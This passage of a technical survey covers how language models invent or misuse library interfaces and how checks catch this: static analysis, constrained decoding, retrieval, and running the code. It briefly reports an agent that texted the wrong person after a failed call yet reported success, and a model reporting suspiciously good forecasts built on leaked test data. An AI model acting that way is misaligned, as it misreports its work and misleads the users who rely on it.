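One problem required a chart made with seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini set the chart's smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Another problem specified PyTorch 1.9.0 but required a statistical function that PyTorch did not add until version 1.11. Misra and colleagues point out that the correct solution uses a different library, SciPy. Finding it requires knowing when PyTorch added the function.

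Models did worst on problems about newly added features, with success rates of 25% to 50%. Retrieved documentation raised the strongest models' success rates by 6 to 10 percentage points, although the search found only about half of the relevant pages. Instructions to reason step by step raised Llama 3.1 from 30.2% to 36.6% but lowered o1, which reasons anyway, from 51.2% to 41.2%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 44.2% to 24.1%. Feedback from a failed test helped much more, raising GPT-4.1-mini from 44.2% to 68.0%.

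The researchers did not run the same problems without the version number, so these scores don't show what it contributed. Cipollone and colleagues made that comparison and found a gain of at most 2 to 3 points on changed PyTorch functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites two earlier benchmarks, VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval, in which models also frequently failed to follow version instructions.

The project's 2026 page still lists the same top results and has no scores for the current generation of models. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.5 rarely used a function from the wrong version, though it still got some parameters wrong. The problem remains for smaller models. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* reports that, in a September 2026 test of version changes, GPT-OSS-20B passed 26.5% of tasks with a basic prompt, 25.3% with retrieved documentation and 29.4% with code retrieved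 from the library itself.

A user who knows what changed in a library can state the change in the prompt instead of the version number. For example, "Use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, not `bw`" supplies a seaborn 0.13 change that the model would otherwise have to recall from training. However, *When LLMs Lag Behind* found that older models often did not follow such a line unless the prompt also contained the function's documentation.

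### When the prompt is wrong

Following the prompt is a mistake if the prompt asks for something that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible. Others named a package, function or setting that does not exist, such as `dotenv-vault-lite`, supposedly a JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. A further 91 requests were similar but possible. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

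The models invented something in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so they could refuse far more often and still make few needless refusals.

How often they invented depended heavily on what was missing:

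| What the request named | Answers with an invention |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent JavaScript package | 94% |
| Nonexistent Rust package | 87% |
| Nonexistent Python package | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java function or class | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

A model can correct a misspelled package name because it resembles a name learned in training, but a well-formed name that nobody has registered is hard to detect because it looks like a real package that rarely appeared in the training data.

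Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms, but only somewhat better at recognizing nonexistent packages. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest at 671 billion parameters, wrote code for all 12 nonexistent JavaScript packages. When Churilov gave a version of the same model ordinary programming requests, only 2.9% of the JavaScript packages it named did not exist. A model that rarely invents packages may therefore still write code for one that the user invents.

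MiniMax-M3 invented something least often, in 23% of its answers overall, but on 28 of 361 requests it reached its output limit while still reasoning and gave no answer. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, so their rates may not hold for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The researchers also found more invention when a request sounded like routine work. Requests phrased as examples for internal documentation led to inventions 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those that began with "I'm learning". Part of this difference may come from the requests themselves, because each was written in only one phrasing. The phrasings ranked in the same order by rate of invention after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but measuring the effect properly would require testing the same requests in every phrasing.

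An earlier study, *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist and colleagues, 2025), was based on the kinds of questions developers ask. Dasu and colleagues cite it as showing that misspelled names and requests with future dates lead models to invent imports. A request for "the best library of next year" assumes knowledge that the model can't have, much as a request for `dotenv-vault-lite` assumes that such a package exists.

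In 19% of the inventions, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues suggest asking whether a request is feasible before asking for code, or having a program hold back code that comes with such a warning. They did not test either idea or a plain instruction such as "if the package does not exist, say so and stop".

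Agents can also hide that a task is impossible by doing a different one. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had written to them. The function for reading messages returned an error message that it was limited to recent history. The agent could have requested fewer messages, but it instead texted the first contact in the address book and reported success. The calls to find a contact and send a message both worked, so a check for error messages at the end would have found nothing wrong.

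### Checks that the prompt can answer

A self-check works differently for a missing parameter than for an invented package. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, a self-check raised the average executable rate by 6 points. The prompt contained the function's documentation, so a model could compare its call with the list of required parameters. An ordinary prompt doesn't show whether a package exists, so the model has to check the name against the same memory that produced it. *PackMonitor* reports that asking models to correct their own invented packages brings only marginal reductions, because a model that is confident about an invented name often misses the error.

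The rule "Use only the four attributes listed above" gives the model a list to check its code against, while "Do not invent attributes" depends on the model having learned which attributes are real. A rule that refers to a list can still fail. In HeuriGym, Gemini 2.5 Flash imported `ortools` even though the prompt listed the available libraries.

Agents seem to follow instructions most reliably when these name the exact form of something they were going to do anyway. For example, the agents whose instruction file named an outdated test folder nearly always used it. An instruction to use given import lines is similar, since the program needs imports anyway. Majdoub and colleagues included one in a system that also retrieves documentation and checks the finished code. On 300 tasks, the whole system reduced library errors by 38% to 55% for five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, but these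 figures don't show how much the instruction contributed. The lamp rule is harder to follow because it adds a step that the user never mentioned.

Advice to phrase rules positively has less support. The prohibition "Do not import library jmp" worked in the XLB project, while the positive rule "The constant omega must be a float" did not. These are single cases, and none of these studies compared a positive and a negative version of the same rule. A rule can also state both what to write and what to avoid. For the strategy that mistakenly defects from the second round on, it could be: "To test whether you cooperated last round, write `if history.my_actions[-1]:`, and do not compare the entry with `Action.C`." The model can copy the code in the first half, and a simple text search can check whether its output follows the second half.

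## Checking the code against the real library

A text search for forbidden comparisons finds only those that someone has thought to forbid. The library is a fuller reference, because it determines which names exist and which arguments each function accepts. Software can check code against the library after the model has finished, while the model is writing, or when the program is run.

### Static analysis

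Static analysis means checking code for errors without running it. A checker parses the code, works out the type of each object, and looks up every attribute and method in a list of what that type offers. It can also compare the arguments of each call with the function's signature.

*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Dash and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for Android code that a model has moved from an old interface to a new one. The checker compares the code with a list taken from the official Android specification. The list contains every method of every class, including inherited methods, with its parameter types, as in `setUsage(int)`. In a preliminary evaluation, the checker found invented names with far fewer false alarms than standard metrics or a language model acting as judge.

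Android programmers mostly use Java and Kotlin, in which every variable has a type before the program runs. Python is harder. The strategies in the public goods game start with `def __call__(self, history):`, which does not give the type of `history`. Mypy, a widely used Python checker, therefore accepts `history.opponent_actions`, since `history` could be any object at all. The strategy's author has to add the type, here assuming that the game's class has the name `History`:

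```python
def __call__(self, history: History) -> Action:
```

Mypy can now report that `opponent_actions` is not one of the four attributes, even if only a rule for the final round uses it. A user can prompt the model to start every strategy with this line.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors static analysis finds in model-written Python code in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*. Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models wrote code for three sets of library tasks, and 8.1% to 40% of their answers used library features that do not exist. The researchers count wrong data types as nonexistent features, so their category includes many representation errors. The tools, which included Mypy and the similar checker Pyright, detected 14% to 85% of the nonexistent features and 16% to 70% of all errors, depending on the model and the tasks.

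These rates are flattering, because a checker can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore read 600 of the failures and judged whether Mypy or Pyright had found the actual problem, and whether any static checker could have:

| Tasks | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
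| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is their estimate of the most that static analysis could catch. That limit depends partly on the quality of the tasks. In Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the failures came from tasks that left the input or output unclear, which checking the code alone cannot resolve. Some asked for a "dataset", for instance, without saying whether that meant a table or an array.

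Much of the gap between the last two columns comes from missing type information. NumPy's `random.choice` picks items from a one-dimensional array, but one program passed it `[(3,3),(3,4)]`, which has two dimensions. The type descriptions available to the checkers did not specify the number of dimensions, so neither checker found the mistake. False alarms are also a problem, since only 34% of the GPT-4 BigCodeBench programs that Pyright flagged had an error.

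Miranda-Pena and colleagues also had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, repair the programs that had failed. With Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without the report, the shares rose to 85.3% and 49.3%. On Odex the gains were larger, but again about the same with and without the report. The report therefore added little to the repair, but the researchers had already run the programs to find the failures, and a checker is most useful before anyone has done that.

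### Blocking a wrong name during generation

Constrained decoding uses the same kind of list earlier, while the model is choosing its next token. Suppose the model has written `history.` and the software has the list of four attributes. A name can take several tokens, so the software has to check each token. It allows `opponent` because `opponent_cooperators` starts that way. For the next token, the model might give `_actions` a probability of 80%, `_history` 15% and `_cooperators` 5%. Only `_cooperators` continues a valid name, so the software sets the other two probabilities to zero, which raises `_cooperators` to 100%. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) arranges the valid names in a tree of tokens to make this check fast. Each complete path through the tree is one name.

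Constrained decoding stops the model from writing `opponent_actions`, but the model may still be following a plan that depends on it. The strategy that punishes repeat offenders would then loop over the number of cooperators in each round, treat each number as one opponent's list of actions, and crash one line later. Constrained decoding works forwards, so it can't change what the model has already written. It can block `math.ceil` in a file that lacks the import, but it can't go back and add `import math`.

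*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version for Java. Whenever a model wrote a dot after an object, static analysis of the whole project listed the valid members and the software blocked everything else. In the paper's example, two models without this constraint invented the members `host` and `port` for a class defined in another file. With six attempts per method, the constraint raised the compilation rate of SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion weights, from 60% to 73%. OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 reached 63% without it. The first name SantaCoder wrote after the dot matched the original code 88% of the time, up from 82%. Most of the remaining mismatches must be real members that the programmer had not used there, which a list of valid names cannot prevent.

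A list of members does not show which arguments each one accepts. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the type rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. One program contained `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number. The paper's software searches for ways to continue the model's code so that it has the required type. It blocked a closing bracket or a comma after `num` but allowed `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

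They tested six open models, the largest with 34 billion weights, on short self-contained problems. Type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set of problems and 52% on the other. Eliminating every syntax error would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%. The share of correct programs rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms when the models wrote programs from scratch. Most of the programs had already compiled without the constraints. With the constraints, Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate of the six, went from 17 compilation errors in 636 programs to 2, and its share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

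The method guarantees valid code only if the model finishes writing it, so some errors remained. For example, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number. The software blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding pointless method calls without completing the line.

### Constraints for web services

Web services have interfaces too, but a program uses them by sending a request to an address instead of calling a named function. A machine-readable specification lists the addresses, the methods each one allows (such as GET to fetch data), and the parameters. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) automatically turns these specifications into constraints on the model's output. Once the model has chosen a method, it can write only addresses that allow it. The address then determines the possible parameters,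 and each parameter determines the type of its value. The model also cannot close the list of parameters until it has written all the required ones.

The researchers tested 24 open models, the newest from 2024, on 395 requests to services such as Slack and Google Calendar. When the models had to write the whole request, an average of 13% of their answers were correct, and 31% used an address and method that do not exist. When the prompt already contained the address, 26% were correct and 39% included an invented parameter. Constrained decoding eliminated all the invented addresses, methods and parameters. Maninger and colleagues also compared it with retrieved documentation. The average relative changes in correct answers were:

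| Method | Whole request | Parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documentation | +113% | −3% |
| Constrained decoding | +209% | +143% |
| Both | +332% | +111% |

The gains are large because the starting rate was low. Even if a model's rate of correct requests tripled from 13% to 39%, most of its requests would still be wrong. The wrong requests would use real addresses and parameters, but not the ones the task needed.

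Retrieved documentation did not help when the model already had the address, because it led the models to fill in optional parameters the task did not need. These parameters are legal, so constraints do not block them. This probably explains why both methods together did worse than constraints alone in the last column. On 28 requests from real projects, retrieval again reduced inventions but barely affected correctness, while constrained decoding helped about as much as in the main test.

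Constraints can also do harm if the list behind them has gaps. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built their list from the descriptions inside Python libraries. Those descriptions do not mention `tf.int32`, a valid number type in TensorFlow, so the software treated it as an error. On Odex, the constraints reduced Qwen3 8B's rate of nonexistent features from 6.0% to 4.4%, but the share of its programs that ran fell from 57.1% to 50.0%, and the share that were correct fell from 33.2% to 28.3%. In another case, the constraints replaced an invalid chart parameter with valid ones, but the chart still lacked the horizontal layout the task required.

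The software needs the model's probabilities for every possible token, which companies generally do not provide for their commercial models, so Maninger and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4o. Mündler and colleagues suggest that the companies could add such constraints themselves, as some already do to guarantee that an answer follows a given data format. For now, most users of Claude, GPT or Gemini have to check the code after the model has written it.

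### Repair from the model's own guess

A wrong name is often a good search term. De-Hallucinator (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) has a model write a first draft, then searches the real interface for names similar to those in the draft. It adds the results to the prompt and has the model write a new version, and it can repeat this several times. A search for `opponent_actions` would probably return `opponent_cooperators` and `my_actions`. If the results include descriptions, these can show the model that the game keeps no record of individual opponents. If the results contain only names, the model may swap in the closest one, which changes what the strategy does.

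Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that adding retrieved names a single time reduced hallucinations by 3%, and that repeating the process improved exact matches of import lines by 15%. Eghbali and Pradel did not check that the code ran.

A validator gives the model more specific feedback. Mali (2026), in *Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested one on 7,784 tasks involving 1,946 functions of Amazon Web Services. The validator compares each call with the official description of the interface, and the model then corrects whatever does not fit. Mali compared this with putting a compact description of the function in the prompt:

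| Method | Calls that fit the interface |
|---|---|
| Neither | 84.8% |
| Repair after a failed check | 96.6% |
| Description in every prompt | 98.4% |
| Description only where a trained predictor judges it necessary | 97.97% |
| Predictor and repair | 98.63% |

Stating the interface worked slightly better than repair but cost far more, because every prompt had to include the description, even though most calls would have been right without it. The combination in the last row cost only 1.16 times as much as using neither. A validator can leave alone every call that fits the interface, whereas Dr.Fix relied on a model's judgement and altered many correct calls. These percentages measure only whether a call fits the interface, so a call that deletes the wrong file would pass as long as its parameters were valid.

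### Running the code and returning the error

Code can also be checked by running it, without a list of names or type information. When Python raises an error at `history.opponent_actions`, the software adds the error message to the prompt and the model rewrites the code. This repeats until the program runs or the attempts run out. The message does not list the attributes that exist, but a coding agent can get them by running `dir(history)`.

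How well this works depends on the model. Mündler and colleagues gave their six models 292 programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. Gemma 2 2B fixed the compilation error in 34% of them and Qwen2.5 32B in 88%. Only 12% of Gemma's results and 65% of Qwen's were correct.

Recent agents still lose a lot of work to such errors. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, describe a system from the bank Morgan Stanley in which agents design and run machine-learning experiments on their own. The agents could search the web and had up to two attempts to repair a failed run. The failure rates nevertheless ranged from 3% to 55%:

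| Experiments | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 38% (17 of 45) | 3% (1 of 37) |
| Forecasting road traffic | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Forecasting electricity use | 55% | – |
| Writing code for graphics processors | 8.7% | 13.6% |

Hogan and colleagues attribute the 55% to interface changes in PyTorch 2.9.1. In the main text they also attribute the 38% to changes in PyTorch, but in the appendix they attribute it mostly to failures of the function `torch.compile` and bugs in the surrounding test program. In the last row, the code mostly ran but gave wrong results. The system ran most of these experiments only once per model, so the table is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at using PyTorch in general.

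The changes they list include the removal of the parameter `verbose` from `ReduceLROnPlateau`, a PyTorch tool that adjusts the speed of training, and the removal of `.total_mem`. PyTorch's name for the amount of memory on a graphics card is `total_memory`, so the models may have invented the shorter name instead of remembering an old one.

When more than 40% of recent runs had failed, a supervising agent looked for a common cause and added a warning to a file that every other agent receives in its prompt. This turns error messages into documentation of the mistakes agents actually make, but only after many runs have failed.

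Some failures produced no error message to learn from. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments with a faulty formula for the score it was supposed to improve, and none of the results were usable. In the electricity experiments, GPT-5.2 reported a few suspiciously good forecasts, probably because information from the test period had leaked into the training data.

### What a check can miss

All four methods can expose `opponent_actions`, but they differ in what else they catch:

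| Failure | Static analysis | Constrained decoding | Search from the model's guess | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | If the checker can work out the object's type | If the software has a list of valid names | If the search finds the right name | If the test reaches the line |
| Wrong call | Wrong number or type of arguments | The same, if the rules cover arguments | If the results include the signature | If the call raises an error |
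| Representation error | If it breaks a declared type | If it breaks a declared type | If the results describe the data | If it raises an error |
| Slip | Most missing imports, typos and syntax errors | Typos and syntax errors, but it cannot add a forgotten import | Rarely | Syntax errors always, others if the test reaches the line |

One strategy compares its own last action with `Action.C`, but the game has recorded that action as `True`. Every name in `history.my_actions[-1] == Action.C` exists, so constrained decoding allows the line and a search has nothing to correct. The code also runs without an error, because Python allows comparisons between any two values.

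Static analysis comes closest to catching this error. Mypy and Pyright both have an optional setting that warns about comparisons between types that can never be equal. If `my_actions` is declared as a list of true/false values, a checker with that setting turned on should report the line. The setting would not help with a strategy that treats a count of opponents as a share, because both are numbers.

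A test of behaviour can catch either mistake, but only if its input makes the faulty code act differently from the correct code. After one round in a group of four, the strategy's own action can be `True` or `False` and the number of cooperating opponents can be 0 to 3, which makes eight possible histories. The correct strategy cooperates in two of them, when its own action was `True` and two or three opponents cooperated. The faulty one defects in all eight, so a test that uses any of the other six histories will miss the mistake.

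### Agents that explore too little

Choosing informative inputs is also hard for models. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) gave models 741 short Python functions without their source code or real names. For each function, a model was given two examples of inputs and outputs, could then call the function with any inputs it chose, and had to describe in words what the function does. The best model, listed in the paper as Claude-4-Opus, gave poor descriptions of more than 45% of the functions.

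Ashok and colleagues used Claude Code to sort the failures of the three strongest models, Claude-4-Opus, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash. Too little exploration accounted for 48.7% of the failures and faulty reasoning for 43.3%. Invention, which in this study means that a model referred to results it had never seen, accounted for 0.7%. This figure does not measure how often these models invent names in a library.

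The models mostly tried ordinary inputs and stopped once they had a plausible explanation. Testing a function with an angle of 0, for example, doesn't reveal whether it expects degrees or radians, because the result is the same in both. The models also sometimes overlooked evidence they already had. One function returned true only if the text contained an uppercase letter right after a lowercase one. Claude-4-Opus saw that `ABC` returned false but still concluded that the function checks for at least one uppercase letter.

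Advice in the prompt to try extreme values or look for counterexamples did not improve the results, but training did. The researchers rewarded smaller models for inputs that really tested their current explanation, and penalized them for stopping with a wrong one. Afterward, Qwen3-8B did about as well as GPT-5-mini. The functions were simple and kept no data between calls, so an unfamiliar library would probably be harder to explore.

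### Libraries designed for agents

If models keep misusing an interface, its author can also change the interface. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, had nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, design libraries for 15 purposes, such as handling tables or parsing web pages. Three smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then used the libraries to write 242 programs. For comparison, they also wrote the programs with an established library by human programmers and with no library at all. The score combines the share of tests passed with how short and simple the program is compared with an expert's:

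| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Established library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |

A library made the programs much shorter but hardly affected how many tests they passed. All the problems could be solved without a library, so this result may not hold for tasks that depend on one.

The researchers examined 810 programs that had used an agent's library, failed some tests and were longer than the expert's version. The most common cause of failed tests (188 cases) was that the agent had found the right function but missed a fact it needed to use it, such as a default value or a required setting. In 131 cases the library lacked the function, and in 123 it had a bug. GPT-5.6 Luna assigned these causes and nobody checked its labels, so the numbers are rough. But they suggest that recent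 agents still make wrong calls even when they can read the whole library, where documentation usually adds little to the source code.

One reason is that the agents do not read everything. GPT-5.6 Luna searched the libraries for names it expected, so it missed functions with other names. At its lowest reasoning setting, it read 2 library files per task and passed 51.4% of the tests. At a high setting, it read 15 files and passed 84.5%. The extra reasoning itself may account for part of that gain.

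Orlanski and colleagues trace 64% of the cases of excess code to libraries that were too rigid or too long-winded to use, and only 14% to missing functions. They then told GPT-6 Astra that only coding agents would use its library, and advised it to write sample programs before designing the interface, include runnable examples, and have other agents try out the result. This raised its score from 44.1 to 46.4, mostly because the programs became shorter, but nearly doubled the cost of designing each library. They did not test the three pieces of advice separately.

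Recording past actions in the public goods game as `Action.C` and `Action.D`, as Axelrod does, is a smaller change that could prevent the true/false mistake.
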